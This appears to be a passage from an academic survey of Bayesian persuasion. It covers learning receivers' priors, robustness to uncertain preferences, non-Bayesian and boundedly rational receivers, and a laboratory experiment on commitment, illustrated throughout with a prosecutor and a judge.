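To estimate roughly how much data this takes, suppose the prosecutor learns the truth about every past defendant, finds that 30 percent were guilty, and designs the investigation as if the guilty share were two standard errors below 30 percent.

| Past cases | Share of guilty defendants he designs for | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.484 |
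| 1,000 | 0.271 | 0.560 |
| 10,000 | 0.291 | 0.587 |

With a hundred times as much data, the sender loses about a ninth as much. Zu proves that the platform's average regret approaches zero and that no algorithm can make it do so faster, apart from logarithmic factors.

Counting states doesn't help if the receiver's prior is wrong and stays wrong. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, consider a sender who knows the true frequencies but has to learn the receiver's prior from her actions. Suppose the prosecutor knows that the judge's prior is between 0.2 and 0.4. He first uses the signal that would leave a judge at 0.3 indifferent after a "guilty" report. If she convicts, her prior is at least 0.3, and if she acquits, it is lower. Each test halves the range, so after ten tests it is 0.0002 wide. He then uses the best signal for his estimate, with a small safety margin.

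The judge may realise that the prosecutor is learning about her beliefs from her decisions. If she acquits when she would rather convict, he will think she is more sceptical than she is and give her more accurate reports in future. Li and Lin's algorithm therefore waits a number of periods before using what it has observed. If the receiver cares less about the future than about the present, a long enough delay means she won't gain by taking a wrong action that makes her much worse off today. She may still take one that makes her only slightly worse off, but this hardly distorts the sender's estimate.

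With this method, regret over T periods grows no faster than (log T)². Li and Lin report that methods that estimate the frequencies of states have regret that grows at least as fast as √T. For a million periods, √T is 1,000 and (log T)² is about 190, although both bounds leave out constants that could matter in practice. The method also suits courts in that the prosecutor needs to see only the verdicts, not who was really guilty. But he must already know what share of defendants is guilty, and Li and Lin prove that the fast learning depends on the receiver's impatience.

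*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) does without a prior. In its example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, a regulator approves or rejects the drug, and both later learn whether it was good. Good and bad drugs can arrive in any order, with no fixed probability of either. The company forecasts the quality of each drug and treats the forecast as if it were a common prior. The forecasts must be calibrated, which means that about 30 percent of the drugs given a 30 percent chance of being good turn out to be good. Known algorithms can produce calibrated forecasts for any sequence of drugs. The company then chooses a trial that works well even if the regulator's response is only approximately optimal.

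Without a prior, the usual definition of a rational receiver no longer applies. Camara and colleagues assume instead that the regulator could not have done much better in hindsight by consistently changing her decisions, given any information her behaviour shows she has. They compare the company's results with those of the single trial design that would have worked best over the whole sequence. They prove that the company's average shortfall approaches zero if the regulator has no private information and the payoffs meet certain conditions.

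The guarantee has limited practical use because the company may need an enormous number of drugs to benefit from it. Part of the bound on its average shortfall shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of drugs, so halving that part takes sixteen times as many drugs. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of states. If the regulator may have private information, the bound includes another term that does not vanish however many drugs there are. This term is the difference between the sender's guaranteed payoff and his best-case payoff, across everything the receiver might privately know. For the prosecutor, the guaranteed payoff is 0.3 and the best-case payoff is 0.6.

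Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, show that the forecasts need to be right on average only over those periods in which they lead to the same signal or the same predicted response. This requirement is much weaker than calibration, and under it the bound grows in proportion to the number of states instead of exponentially.

Camara and colleagues require that the sender be nearly indifferent between two actions whenever the receiver is. The prosecutor's problem violates this, because his whole payoff depends on a verdict about which the judge is indifferent. Collina and colleagues also relax this requirement for persuasion with two states. They use "stable" signals, under which any departure from the receiver's best action either noticeably lowers her payoff or barely affects the sender's. The prosecutor can get such a signal by reporting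 slightly fewer innocent defendants as guilty. Outside two-state persuasion, Collina and colleagues give an example of a game in which no stable signal or contract is close to optimal for the sender.

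## When the sender does not know what the receiver wants

The prosecutor's usual signal raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5 after a "guilty" report, so he wins no cases if she actually requires 0.51 to convict. With two states and two verdicts, this is the same problem as a mistaken prior, since a more sceptical judge acts just like one with a higher threshold. Uncertainty about preferences can cause a different problem when there are more than two actions, because a tiny change in the receiver's payoffs can mean that she never takes the sender's favourite action, whatever she believes.

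### A known distribution of thresholds

Suppose the court assigns judges at random and their action thresholds are uniform between 0 and 1. A judge whose belief in guilt is μ then convicts with probability μ. The prosecutor's average payoff therefore equals the average posterior, which Bayes plausibility fixes at 0.3, so he gains nothing from persuasion whatever signal he chooses. If he stays silent, the 30 percent of judges with thresholds below 0.3 convict everyone. Under full disclosure, all judges convict the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. His usual signal produces 600 "guilty" reports per 1,000 defendants, and half the judges convict on each, which gives 300 convictions on average.

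He gains again if the thresholds are closer together. If they are uniform between 0.5 and 0.6, his best signal raises the belief to 0.6, where every judge convicts, and he wins 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50 percent of cases. If he could learn each judge's threshold, he would win 54.7 percent on average. Judges benefit from his ignorance. A judge with a threshold of 0.5 makes a just decision 80 percent of the time when he doesn't know her threshold, compared with 70 percent when he does.

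Kolotilin, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, give a general treatment of the case where the receiver chooses between two actions. The state and the receiver's type are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and she acts if she expects the state to be at least as high as her type. The sender knows only how types are distributed. He could try to do better by asking for her type and tailoring the information to her answer, but she may have a reason to lie. The prosecutor, for example, would like to give lenient judges a vague test and strict judges an accurate one, but a lenient judge would then claim to be strict to get the accurate test.

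Kolotilin and colleagues prove that asking the receiver for her type and tailoring the signal to her answer does no better for the sender than a single public signal. Under any scheme that elicits honest answers, the receiver's expected payoff is a convex function of her type. This function lies between her payoffs under silence and under full disclosure, and its slope determines how often each type acts. A public signal can produce any such function, and the sender's payoff depends only on that function. The proof assumes that payoffs are linear in the state.

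The best public signal depends on the shape of the distribution of receiver types. If the sender cares only about getting the receiver to act, he should disclose everything when higher types are always more common than lower ones, and nothing when they are always less common. Many applied models use log-concave densities (those whose logarithm is concave), such as the normal. For these, the best signal is upper censorship, in which the sender reveals the exact state when it is below a cutoff and otherwise reveals only that it is above. A rating agency could do this by giving all good securities the same top grade and distinguishing finely among the rest. Cautious investors would then buy securities with the top grade, and bolder investors would also buy some with lower grades.

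For example, suppose a product's quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and buyers' types have a triangular density that peaks at one half. The seller should reveal the quality only when it is below about 0.23. He then makes a sale 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if he reveals nothing or everything.

This also changes the example of the lobbyist and the politician. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, the lobbyist pays for a fully revealing study or none, however extreme his ideal policy is. In Kolotilin and colleagues' version, the politician can only adopt or reject a policy, and she has a private leaning. If the density of leanings is log-concave, the lobbyist commissions a study that is vague about favourable results, and a more extreme lobbyist reveals less. This fits better with the impression that industry-funded research favours industry.

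One objection is that the sender now has to know the distribution of preferences exactly, which may be no easier than knowing one receiver's preferences. But mistakes about a smooth distribution tend to do less harm. If the thresholds in the example actually run from 0.5 to 0.61, the prosecutor who designs for 0.6 loses one eleventh of his convictions instead of all of them.

### Knowing only the average

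In Sapiro-Gheiler (2021), *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences*, the sender knows only the average of the threshold distribution and uses the max-min criterion. Suppose the prosecutor knows that thresholds average 0.5. If he aims for a belief of 0.5 as usual, he may win no convictions, since every judge's threshold could be at or just above 0.5. His best signal instead reveals for certain that 400 of the defendants are innocent and spreads the posteriors of the other 600 evenly between 0 and 1. A judge with threshold t then convicts with probability 0.6 × (1 − t). Because this probability is linear in t, only the average threshold matters, and the overall probability of conviction is 0.3 under every distribution with an average of 0.5.

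That is half of what he would get if he knew that every judge's threshold was 0.5. The ratio is the same for any average threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. If the average is 0.4, for instance, he can guarantee 0.375, compared with 0.75 if he knew that every threshold was 0.4.

Sapiro-Gheiler argues that a politician with limited data can estimate voters' average threshold much more precisely than the whole distribution. This argument is weak because the errors in both estimates shrink at the same rate, with the square root of the sample size. The model seems more useful when the sender has a published average and no data on individuals.

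### A range of thresholds and the regret criterion

Now suppose the prosecutor faces one judge and knows only that her threshold is between 0.5 and 0.6. Under the max-min criterion, he designs his signal for a threshold of 0.6. He reports every guilty defendant and 2/7 of the innocent ones as "guilty", and wins half his cases wherever in that range her threshold lies.

Under the regret criterion, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, the sender chooses the signal whose largest possible regret is smallest. His regret for a single decision is the difference between the best payoff he could have obtained if he had known the receiver's preferences and the payoff he gets.

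In the prosecutor's case, this signal is partly random. With probability 0.82, he uses the signal designed for 0.6, which recommends convicting 500 of every 1,000 defendants. Otherwise, he recommends convicting a randomly chosen number between 500 and 600. He always recommends convicting all the guilty, and the judge knows how many defendants the recommendation covers.

| Signal | Conviction rate if threshold is 0.5 | Conviction rate if threshold is 0.6 | Largest regret |
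|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Designed for 0.6 (max-min) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Regret-minimising | 0.509 | 0.409 | 0.091 |

The regret-minimising signal is hard to recommend here. It reduces the largest regret by less than 0.01 and does worse than the max-min signal unless the judge's threshold is below about 0.507.

The choice between the max-min and regret criteria is closer when the sender knows very little. Suppose the prosecutor knows only that the judge will convict someone who is certainly guilty. Under the max-min criterion, he discloses everything and gets a payoff of 0.3. But if the judge is willing to convict when the probability of guilt is 0.3, he could have had everyone convicted by disclosing nothing, so his regret may be as high as 0.7. To minimise regret, he recommends convicting a random share of defendants between 37 and 100 percent, with smaller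 shares more likely.

| Judge's threshold | Best possible conviction rate | Full disclosure | Regret-minimising signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0 |

His regret is now never more than 0.37, though he wins no cases before a very strict judge.

This signal comes from *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021), which studies a receiver who chooses whether to act. The sender's payoff is 1 if she acts and 0 if she doesn't, so his regret is at most 1.

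| What the sender knows about the receiver | Smallest regret he can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with two states | 1/2 |
| Nothing, with n states | Between 1 − 2/√n and 1 − 1/(4n²) |
| How she ranks the states | At most 1/e, or about 0.37 |

If the prosecutor knows nothing about the judge's preferences, he cannot be sure that she prefers convicting the guilty. He can still limit his regret to 1/2 by bringing her belief to 0 or to 0.6 with equal probability. If she convicts at either belief, he wins at least half his cases. If she convicts at neither, either she never convicts or her threshold is above 0.6, and he could not have won half his cases with any other strategy.

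When there are many states, a sender who knows nothing about the receiver's preferences can fail almost every time, even where an informed sender would nearly always succeed. Suppose there are n states, and acting is very good for the receiver in one, disastrous in about √n, and mildly bad in the rest. A sender who knew which was which could send the same message in the good state and the mildly bad ones, and she would nearly always act. Without this knowledge, he will almost always either leave the good state out of a message or include a disastrous one, and in either case she will not act. With 10,000 states, his regret is at least 0.98.

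The sender avoids this if he knows how the receiver ranks the states, for example because a buyer always prefers higher quality. The bound of 1/e then holds for any number of states. The exact figure depends only on the prior probability p of the receiver's favourite state. It is 1/e if p is at most 1/e, and −p × ln p otherwise. If the sender instead wants to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, he can secure at most 1/(1 + ln(1/p)). This is 45 percent for the prosecutor, but it approaches zero as the favourite state becomes less likely.

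Babichenko and colleagues also point out that the max-min criterion is useless to a sender who knows nothing about what the receiver wants. The receiver might never act, so every signal has a worst-case payoff of zero. Such a receiver causes the sender no regret, because no signal would have persuaded her. Babichenko and colleagues leave receivers with more than two actions as an open problem.

### When a tiny doubt costs almost everything

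A prosecutor who is slightly unsure of the judge's threshold loses little if he allows for the uncertainty. If he knows that the threshold is between 0.499 and 0.501, he can design for 0.501 and get a payoff of 0.599. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows that when the receiver has three actions, equally small uncertainty can cause the sender a very large loss. In its example, a job candidate is qualified with probability 0.5 and chooses who will write his reference letters. The recruiter can reject him, offer a short-term contract or offer a long-term contract, which are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 to him. Her payoffs are as follows.

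| | Reject | Short-term contract | Long-term contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Qualified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts if she is certain that the candidate is qualified. If she breaks the tie in his favour, his payoff from full disclosure is 0.5. But if a long-term contract with a qualified candidate is worth 0.8399 to her instead of 0.84, she never offers one, whatever she believes. She offers a short-term contract if the probability that he is qualified is at least 0.75, so he can get that contract two thirds of the time, and his payoff falls to 0.067.

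The two criteria lead to very different choices for a candidate who doesn't know whether the employer's payoff is above or below 0.84. Under max-min, he secures the short-term contract as often as possible and gets 0.067. If she would have offered a long-term contract, he has given up about 0.43. If he instead discloses everything and she would not have offered one, he gets 0.05 and has given up only 0.017. Minimising regret is clearly more sensible here. Max-min works well for the prosecutor facing a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 because it secures most of what he could have got, but it guarantees the candidate very little.

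Gradwohl and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a problem has either all or none of these four properties:

- An analyst who is slightly wrong about the receiver's payoffs still predicts the sender's best payoff almost correctly. They call this continuity.
- A max-min sender who knows each of her payoffs only to within a tiny interval still gets almost the commitment payoff.
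- The same is true of a sender who minimises regret.
- The sender can get as close as he likes to the commitment payoff even if she breaks every tie against him.

All four hold exactly when some optimal signal produces only beliefs that meet two conditions. First, the action the sender is counting on at that belief must be optimal for the receiver over a full-dimensional set of beliefs (an interval with two states, an area with three). Second, if another action is equally good for the receiver at every belief, the sender must be indifferent between the two actions at the belief the signal produces.

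The prosecutor's problem meets both conditions. Conviction is optimal for the judge at every belief from 0.5 to 1, so the prosecutor can bring her belief slightly above 0.5, where small errors no longer matter. The candidate cannot do this, because the recruiter offers a long-term contract only at a belief of exactly 1. The theorem concerns the sender's payoff, and he may have to change his signal to get it. If the prosecutor keeps his usual signal, he still loses every case before a judge with a threshold of 0.501.

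Small errors about the receiver's payoffs can raise the sender's best payoff only slightly, so any discontinuous change in that payoff must be a drop.

*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) uses an example to show why the condition on equally good actions matters. A judge considers life imprisonment and the death penalty equally just, while the prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence. When the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, his usual signal earns him 0.6 if the judge chooses life imprisonment and −0.6 if she chooses death. If he expects her to break ties against him, he does best by revealing nothing, which earns him 0. Every payoff between 0 and 0.6 for the prosecutor occurs in some equilibrium.

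Lipnowski and colleagues prove that ties don't affect the sender's payoff if every action that is ever optimal for the receiver is her only optimal action at some belief. When this holds and the sender cares only about the receiver's action, he gets nearly the commitment payoff even in his worst equilibrium if his commitment is slightly imperfect.

### What "generic" promises

Lipnowski and colleagues show that ties are irrelevant for almost all receiver payoffs. Gradwohl and colleagues combine this finding with their equivalence result and conclude that all four properties hold for almost all such payoffs. If someone drew the recruiter's six payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of the properties failed would be zero.

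This suggests that the model usually behaves well, but it is less help to someone with a particular problem, because real payoffs aren't drawn at random and institutions can create exact ties. Gradwohl and colleagues describe an official who can accept an application, deny it or forward it to a second official. If her superiors punish her for wrongly accepting but hardly care about other mistakes, she accepts only when she is certain, like the recruiter.

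Compromises can cause the same trouble. Suppose an official must give a prize to one of two people and can toss a coin to decide. If she cares only about who deserves it more, tossing the coin is optimal only when she thinks both are equally likely to be more deserving. A sender who wants her to toss the coin can then lose everything if the official even slightly dislikes tossing coins.

A problem may also be very close to one of the exceptions. If a long-term contract with a qualified candidate is worth 0.85 to the recruiter, she offers one when her belief is at least 0.977. The candidate can then get 0.51, and his problem has all four properties. But if the true value is 0.83, he can get only 0.067. Gradwohl and colleagues show that no single margin of error is small enough for every problem that has the four properties.

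It is therefore more useful to measure the margin directly, as the smallest change in the receiver's payoffs that would stop her from taking the action the sender is counting on. For this recruiter the margin is 0.01. The prosecutor's margin is much larger, because the judge would stop convicting altogether only if convicting a guilty defendant became no better for her than acquitting one.

### Receivers who take any nearly best action

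A sender may be slightly wrong about several things at once. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with a seller whose apples are good with probability 1/3. A buyer gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 from a bad one. The seller describes every good apple and 49.9 percent of the bad ones as "probably good", and sells almost two thirds of his apples. He sells none if the buyer's prior probability that an apple is good is 0.32, if a good apple is worth 0.98 to her, or if his randomising device describes 50.1 percent of the bad apples as "probably good".

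Yang and Zhang cover all such errors with one assumption. After each message, the receiver may take any action whose expected payoff is less than δ below the best, and the sender plans for the one that is worst for him. Yang and Zhang do not assign probabilities to her mistakes. For the prosecutor, δ has the same effect as a higher threshold. The judge gets μ from convicting and 1 − μ from acquitting, so the prosecutor can be sure of a conviction only if μ is at least (1 + δ)/2. With δ = 0.2 this is 0.6, and he again gets 0.5.

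With more states, the sender can lose half his payoff if he only recommends actions. In a medical version of Yang and Zhang's example, a patient has disease A or disease B, with nearly equal probability, or very rarely a third disease that no treatment helps. There is one treatment for A and one for B. The laboratory and the doctor both get 1 if the treatment matches the disease and 0 otherwise, and δ is 1. The doctor is then sure to choose the right treatment only if she is certain of the disease.

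If the laboratory always names the disease, nearly every patient gets the right treatment. If it can only recommend a treatment, it has to recommend one even when the patient has the rare disease, say the treatment for B. A doctor who sees this recommendation then can't be certain that the patient has B and may choose the treatment for A. The laboratory's payoff falls to about one half.

The usual argument for recommendations relies on merging all messages that lead to the same action. Here, merging "disease B" with "rare disease" makes the wrong treatment acceptable in cases where the doctor would otherwise have ruled it out. The example is extreme because δ is as large as everything the doctor has at stake, so it does not show how much recommendations lose when receivers make only small mistakes.

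The sender can still merge messages without loss if they all leave the receiver with the same best action and the same set of acceptable actions. With n actions, the sender therefore needs at most n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ messages, which is four with two actions and more than ten million with twenty.

Yang and Zhang write the sender's problem as a linear programme over these messages, which is practical when there are few actions. When there are few states, most sets of actions are not the acceptable set at any belief, and their algorithm finds those that are without checking every set. For a fixed number of states, it runs in time polynomial in the number of actions. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always find it unless P = NP. They also give an algorithm that comes within any chosen error of the optimum in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than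 any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

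## Receivers and senders who do not behave as the model says

A judge who sees a "guilty" report must estimate the probability that the defendant is guilty, then choose the verdict that suits it. She can go wrong at either step. If she updates badly but chooses well, she still has a threshold for convicting, and the prosecutor only has to find out where it is. If she chooses unreliably, no report makes a conviction certain. Experimenters have found both kinds of mistake in receivers, and also a mistake by senders that reduces senders' payoffs more than the receivers' mistakes do.

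### Judges who misread the evidence

de Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who updates by Bayes' rule and a receiver who may not. Their results cover every updating rule that has a distortion function D. If a Bayesian would hold the posterior ν after a message, the receiver holds D(ν). The function may depend on the prior but not on the signal. A rule has such a function exactly when the receiver's belief depends only on how likely the message was in each state relative to the others. The wording of the message and the other messages she might have seen must make no difference.

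Under-reaction is a simple case, and one that Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, describe as well documented in experiments. The receiver moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior:

D(ν) = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × ν

The number χ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the judge puts on the prior rather than on the Bayesian posterior. Suppose χ = 0.2. After the prosecutor's usual "guilty" report, a Bayesian would believe in guilt with probability 0.5, but the judge believes in it with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46 and acquits. To bring her to 0.5, the prosecutor needs a report that would bring a Bayesian to 0.55.

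Concavification still works because the correct posteriors still average to the prior, and each one leads the receiver to a single known belief. The sender redraws his payoff graph so that its height at each correct posterior ν is what he gets from a receiver who believes D(ν), then draws the concave curve over the new graph. Here the step moves from 0.5 to 0.55, and the height of the curve at the prior is 0.3 ÷ 0.55 = 0.545. Some receivers take even a meaningless message as good or bad news, and with them the sender must also check whether sending nothing would be better for him.

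| χ | Correct posterior needed to convict | Share of innocent defendants reported as guilty | Conviction rate | Judge's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 43% | 0.600 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 35% | 0.545 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 18% | 0.429 | 0.87 |
| 5/7 | 1 | 0% | 0.300 | 1 |
| Above 5/7 | None is enough | – | 0 | 0.70 |

Up to a point, under-reacting helps the judge make better decisions, because the prosecutor has to give her more accurate reports. de Clippel and Zhang find the same for a consumer biased against a seller's product. The benefit depends on the sender knowing about the bias. A prosecutor who doesn't know about it uses his usual signal, and the judge acquits everyone.

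Other mistakes hurt the receiver. A judge with base-rate neglect gives too little weight to how common guilt is. Suppose she uses the square root of the prior odds, so that 3 to 7 becomes about 0.65 to 1, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule. The prosecutor can then report 65 percent of innocent defendants as guilty and win 76 percent of his cases. Her average payoff falls to 0.54, below the 0.7 she would get by ignoring him, whereas seeing evidence can never lower a Bayesian judge's average payoff.

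A receiver's under-reaction to evidence never helps a sender who cares only about her action, as the prosecutor does, but it can help one whose payoff also depends on the state. In de Clippel and Zhang's example, a manager decides whether to launch a venture and whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe earns 1 from running a good one and loses 2 from running a bad one. Bob magnifies both gains and losses, so the manager prefers him once she is more than 80 percent sure that the venture is good. Abe designs a preliminary study of the venture. If the manager is Bayesian, he must keep her belief from rising above 0.8 to avoid losing the job to Bob, and his expected payoff is 0.25. If she under-reacts with χ = 0.1, he can make favourable results reliable enough to justify a belief of 0.83 and still keep the job, which raises his expected payoff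 to 0.3.

If two receivers use different updating rules, and neither rule's distortion function maps two posteriors to the same belief, then there is some problem in which the sender strictly prefers to face the first receiver and another in which he strictly prefers the second. A sender therefore can't rely on a general rule such as "biased receivers are easier to persuade".

### Evidence that arrives in pieces

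Some common mistakes have no distortion function. A receiver with correlation neglect treats related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose the prosecutor runs one test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for 92 percent of the innocent, and has ten witnesses report the same result. A Bayesian judge learns almost nothing. A judge who takes the ten reports for ten separate tests multiplies the odds of guilt by 1/0.92 ten times, which is just enough to raise her belief to 0.5, so she convicts 94 percent of defendants. With more copies, the prosecutor can bring that rate as close to 1 as he likes. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin proved that a sender facing such a receiver can generally get close to his ideal outcome. He cannot find this signal by concavification, because the receiver's belief depends on how many copies she sees as well as on the correct posterior.

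The prosecutor can also gain from running a second test after the optimal signal if the judge under-reacts to evidence, because she is never certain of innocence. With a Bayesian judge, the second test gains nothing. With χ = 0.2, a report that proves innocence lowers the judge's belief in guilt to 0.06 instead of zero. If she then treats 0.06 as her new prior, the prosecutor can run a second test that is positive for all guilty defendants and for 4 percent of the innocent. A positive result raises her belief back to 0.5, so she convicts someone whose innocence the first report had proved. The second test raises the conviction rate from 0.545 to 0.564.

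Azrieli and Das show that a sender can gain from this kind of sequential persuasion in many standard settings. If the sender shares the receiver's bias, his best payoff is the same as if neither had it. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) analyses persuasion in two steps and reduces the second step to de Clippel and Zhang's problem, so concavification applies again. The gain from using two steps depends on how the receiver combines old and new evidence. If her final belief is the same whether the evidence arrives together or in steps, the sender can put both steps into one signal and gains nothing from the delay.

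The rule that a sender needs only one message per action can also fail when the receiver makes mistakes in updating. Suppose there are three equally likely states, A, B and C, and the receiver over-reacts by squaring the probability of the message in each state before she applies Bayes' rule. The sender always sends one message in state B and another in state C, and in state A he sends each half the time. After either message, she gives A a probability of 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. If he merges the two messages, she learns nothing and gives A a probability of 1/3. A receiver who acts only when A has a probability of at most 1/4 would therefore act after either separate message but not after the merged one.

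de Clippel and Zhang prove that, with three or more states and a one-to-one distortion function, merging is always safe only if the function turns straight lines of beliefs into straight lines. Under-reaction passes this test and over-reaction by squaring fails it. With two states, it is enough that stronger evidence always produces a stronger belief. For any rule with a distortion function, whenever an optimal signal exists, the sender can achieve the optimum with at most as many messages as there are states.

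### Judges who sometimes choose the worse verdict

McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 model of quantal response assumes that the receiver updates correctly but chooses with some randomness. She usually takes the better action, and she is less likely to make a mistake when it would lose her more. If v(a) is her expected payoff from action a, she chooses it with probability proportional to exp(β × v(a)). The number β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches the receiver of the standard model. Quantal response assigns probabilities to her mistakes, whereas the last section considered the worst case for a receiver who may take any nearly best action.

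The judge gains μ − (1 − μ) = 2μ − 1 by convicting instead of acquitting, so she convicts with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(2μ − 1)))

This curve rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 and equals one half at μ = 0.5. The prosecutor's best signal still includes one message that proves innocence. The other message should produce the belief at which a straight line from the curve's left end is tangent to the curve.

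| β | Chance that the judge convicts at a belief of 0.6 | Best belief after "guilty" | Conviction rate with the best signal | Conviction rate with the usual signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 100% | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.52 | 0.568 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.444 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.382 | 0.303 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.73 | 0.364 | 0.348 |

The usual signal leaves the judge indifferent, and an indifferent judge now convicts half the time, so her convictions after 600 "guilty" reports fall to 300. For this judge, at every finite β, the usual signal produces exactly as many convictions as full disclosure.

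Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study this problem for a receiver with two actions and any finite number of states. When the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, they prove that a censorship signal, like the rating agency's in the last section, is optimal at every β. The sender pools the states where the receiver gains most from acting and reveals the rest, though he may pool the state at the cutoff only some of the time. The sender should pool fewer states when the receiver is less rational. Similarly, the prosecutor in the table has to be more accurate when β is lower.

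A sender who does not know how rational the receiver is can use the censorship signal that would be best for a fully rational one. It earns him at least half of what he could have earned if he knew β. Feng and colleagues show that this signal cannot guarantee more than half, and the second row of the table comes close to that limit, since 0.3 is 53 percent of 0.568. The prosecutor does worst, relative to what he could have won, before a judge who is almost perfectly rational. Such a judge needs only a slightly higher belief to convict nearly every time, and the usual signal does not quite produce that belief. Full disclosure does equally well in this example, so a guarantee of one half is modest for the prosecutor.

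The guarantee disappears when the sender's payoff depends on the state, for example because a platform earns more from some videos than from others. Feng and colleagues prove that no signal then secures any fixed share of the optimum for every β, even with two states. If the sender knows β to within some factor, he can still secure a share in the two-state case, but the share may shrink in proportion to that factor. Even when he knows β exactly, the payoff from censorship with m states can be smaller than the optimum by a factor that grows in proportion to m. Some optimal signal never leaves the receiver in doubt between more than two states, but it may need up to m(m + 1)/2 messages. A signal with 2m messages can always earn at least a quarter of the optimum.

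### A laboratory test of commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, ran an experiment that includes cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion as variants of one game. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever she guesses red. The prior is therefore 1/3 and her threshold is 1/2. The game has three stages:

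1. The sender chooses, for each colour, the probabilities of the messages "red", "blue" and an empty message. The receiver sees this rule.
2. The sender learns the colour and may secretly revise the rule.
3. The computer draws the message from the original rule with probability ρ and from the revised rule otherwise. The receiver guesses.

As in the earlier calculation for the prosecutor, ρ is the probability that the announced rule binds. Fréchette and colleagues set it at 0.2, 0.8 or 1 and ran two treatments at each value, with 384 New York University undergraduates in all. In one treatment the sender could send any message. In the other, messages were verifiable, so he could send the empty message but could not call a blue ball red or a red one blue. Each subject kept one role for 25 paid rounds, with changing partners and full feedback. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

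With full commitment, the verifiability rule should make no difference. A sender who may lie should say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and a sender who may not lie can get the same result by sending the empty message in those cases. Less commitment should make messages less informative when the sender can lie, because he will say "red" for every ball once he gets the chance to revise. It should make them more informative when he cannot lie, because he will then reveal every red ball.

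The researchers measured how much senders revealed by the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guesses a perfect Bayesian receiver would make. It is 0 if the messages are useless, 1 if they reveal everything, and 0.5 at the sender's optimum. When the rule bound 80 percent of the time, the results went in the predicted directions. When senders could lie, the correlation averaged 0.43 under the rules they first chose and 0.02 after revision. When messages were verifiable, the average rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Receivers also understood that the announced rule mattered more when it was more likely to bind. With full commitment and messages that could be false, they guessed red after a "red" message 40 percentage points more often when the announced rule put the probability of red above one half than when it put it below. When the rule bound only 20 percent of the time (ρ = 0.2), the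 difference was 6 points.

The amounts were further from the theory.

| Probability that the rule binds | Verifiable: predicted | Verifiable: observed | Unverifiable: predicted | Unverifiable: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

With full commitment, the theory predicts that senders will reveal the same amount whether or not messages are verifiable. Instead, they revealed too much when messages were verifiable and they could not lie (0.77), and too little when they could lie (0.34).

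### Commitment blindness

Fréchette and colleagues trace much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that senders behave as if they had no commitment at all. When such senders can lie, their messages are as uninformative as the prosecutor's cheap talk. When they cannot lie, they reveal everything, as in ordinary disclosure. The same mistake can therefore make messages less informative than the model predicts if the rules allow lying, and more informative if they don't.

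In the treatments with ρ = 0.8, each sender acts both with and without commitment, so the results show directly whether commitment changes what senders do. A clustering algorithm sorted the senders' strategies into four groups per treatment. Where senders could lie, 30 percent of strategies were to say "red" for every ball in both stages, while 46 percent were close to the theory's prediction. Where they could not lie, 33 percent were to reveal red balls and stay silent about blue ones in both stages, and only 23 percent were close to the prediction. A prosecutor who behaved the same way with and without commitment would announce a rule that reports every defendant as guilty. The judge would ignore his reports, and he would lose the 60 percent of cases he could have won.

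Aversion to lying does not explain the gap, because people who dislike lying would reveal more when false messages are possible, and the senders revealed less than predicted. Receivers' mistakes can't account for it directly, because informativeness is measured as if receivers were Bayesian. Mistakes could still change the sender's best strategy, so Fréchette and colleagues estimated how actual receivers responded and calculated the sender's best reply. Its informativeness was 0.75 with verifiable messages and 0.60 without. That difference would explain only about a third of the gap. It also makes the unverifiable case more puzzling, since the best reply was to reveal more than the theory predicts, but senders revealed less.

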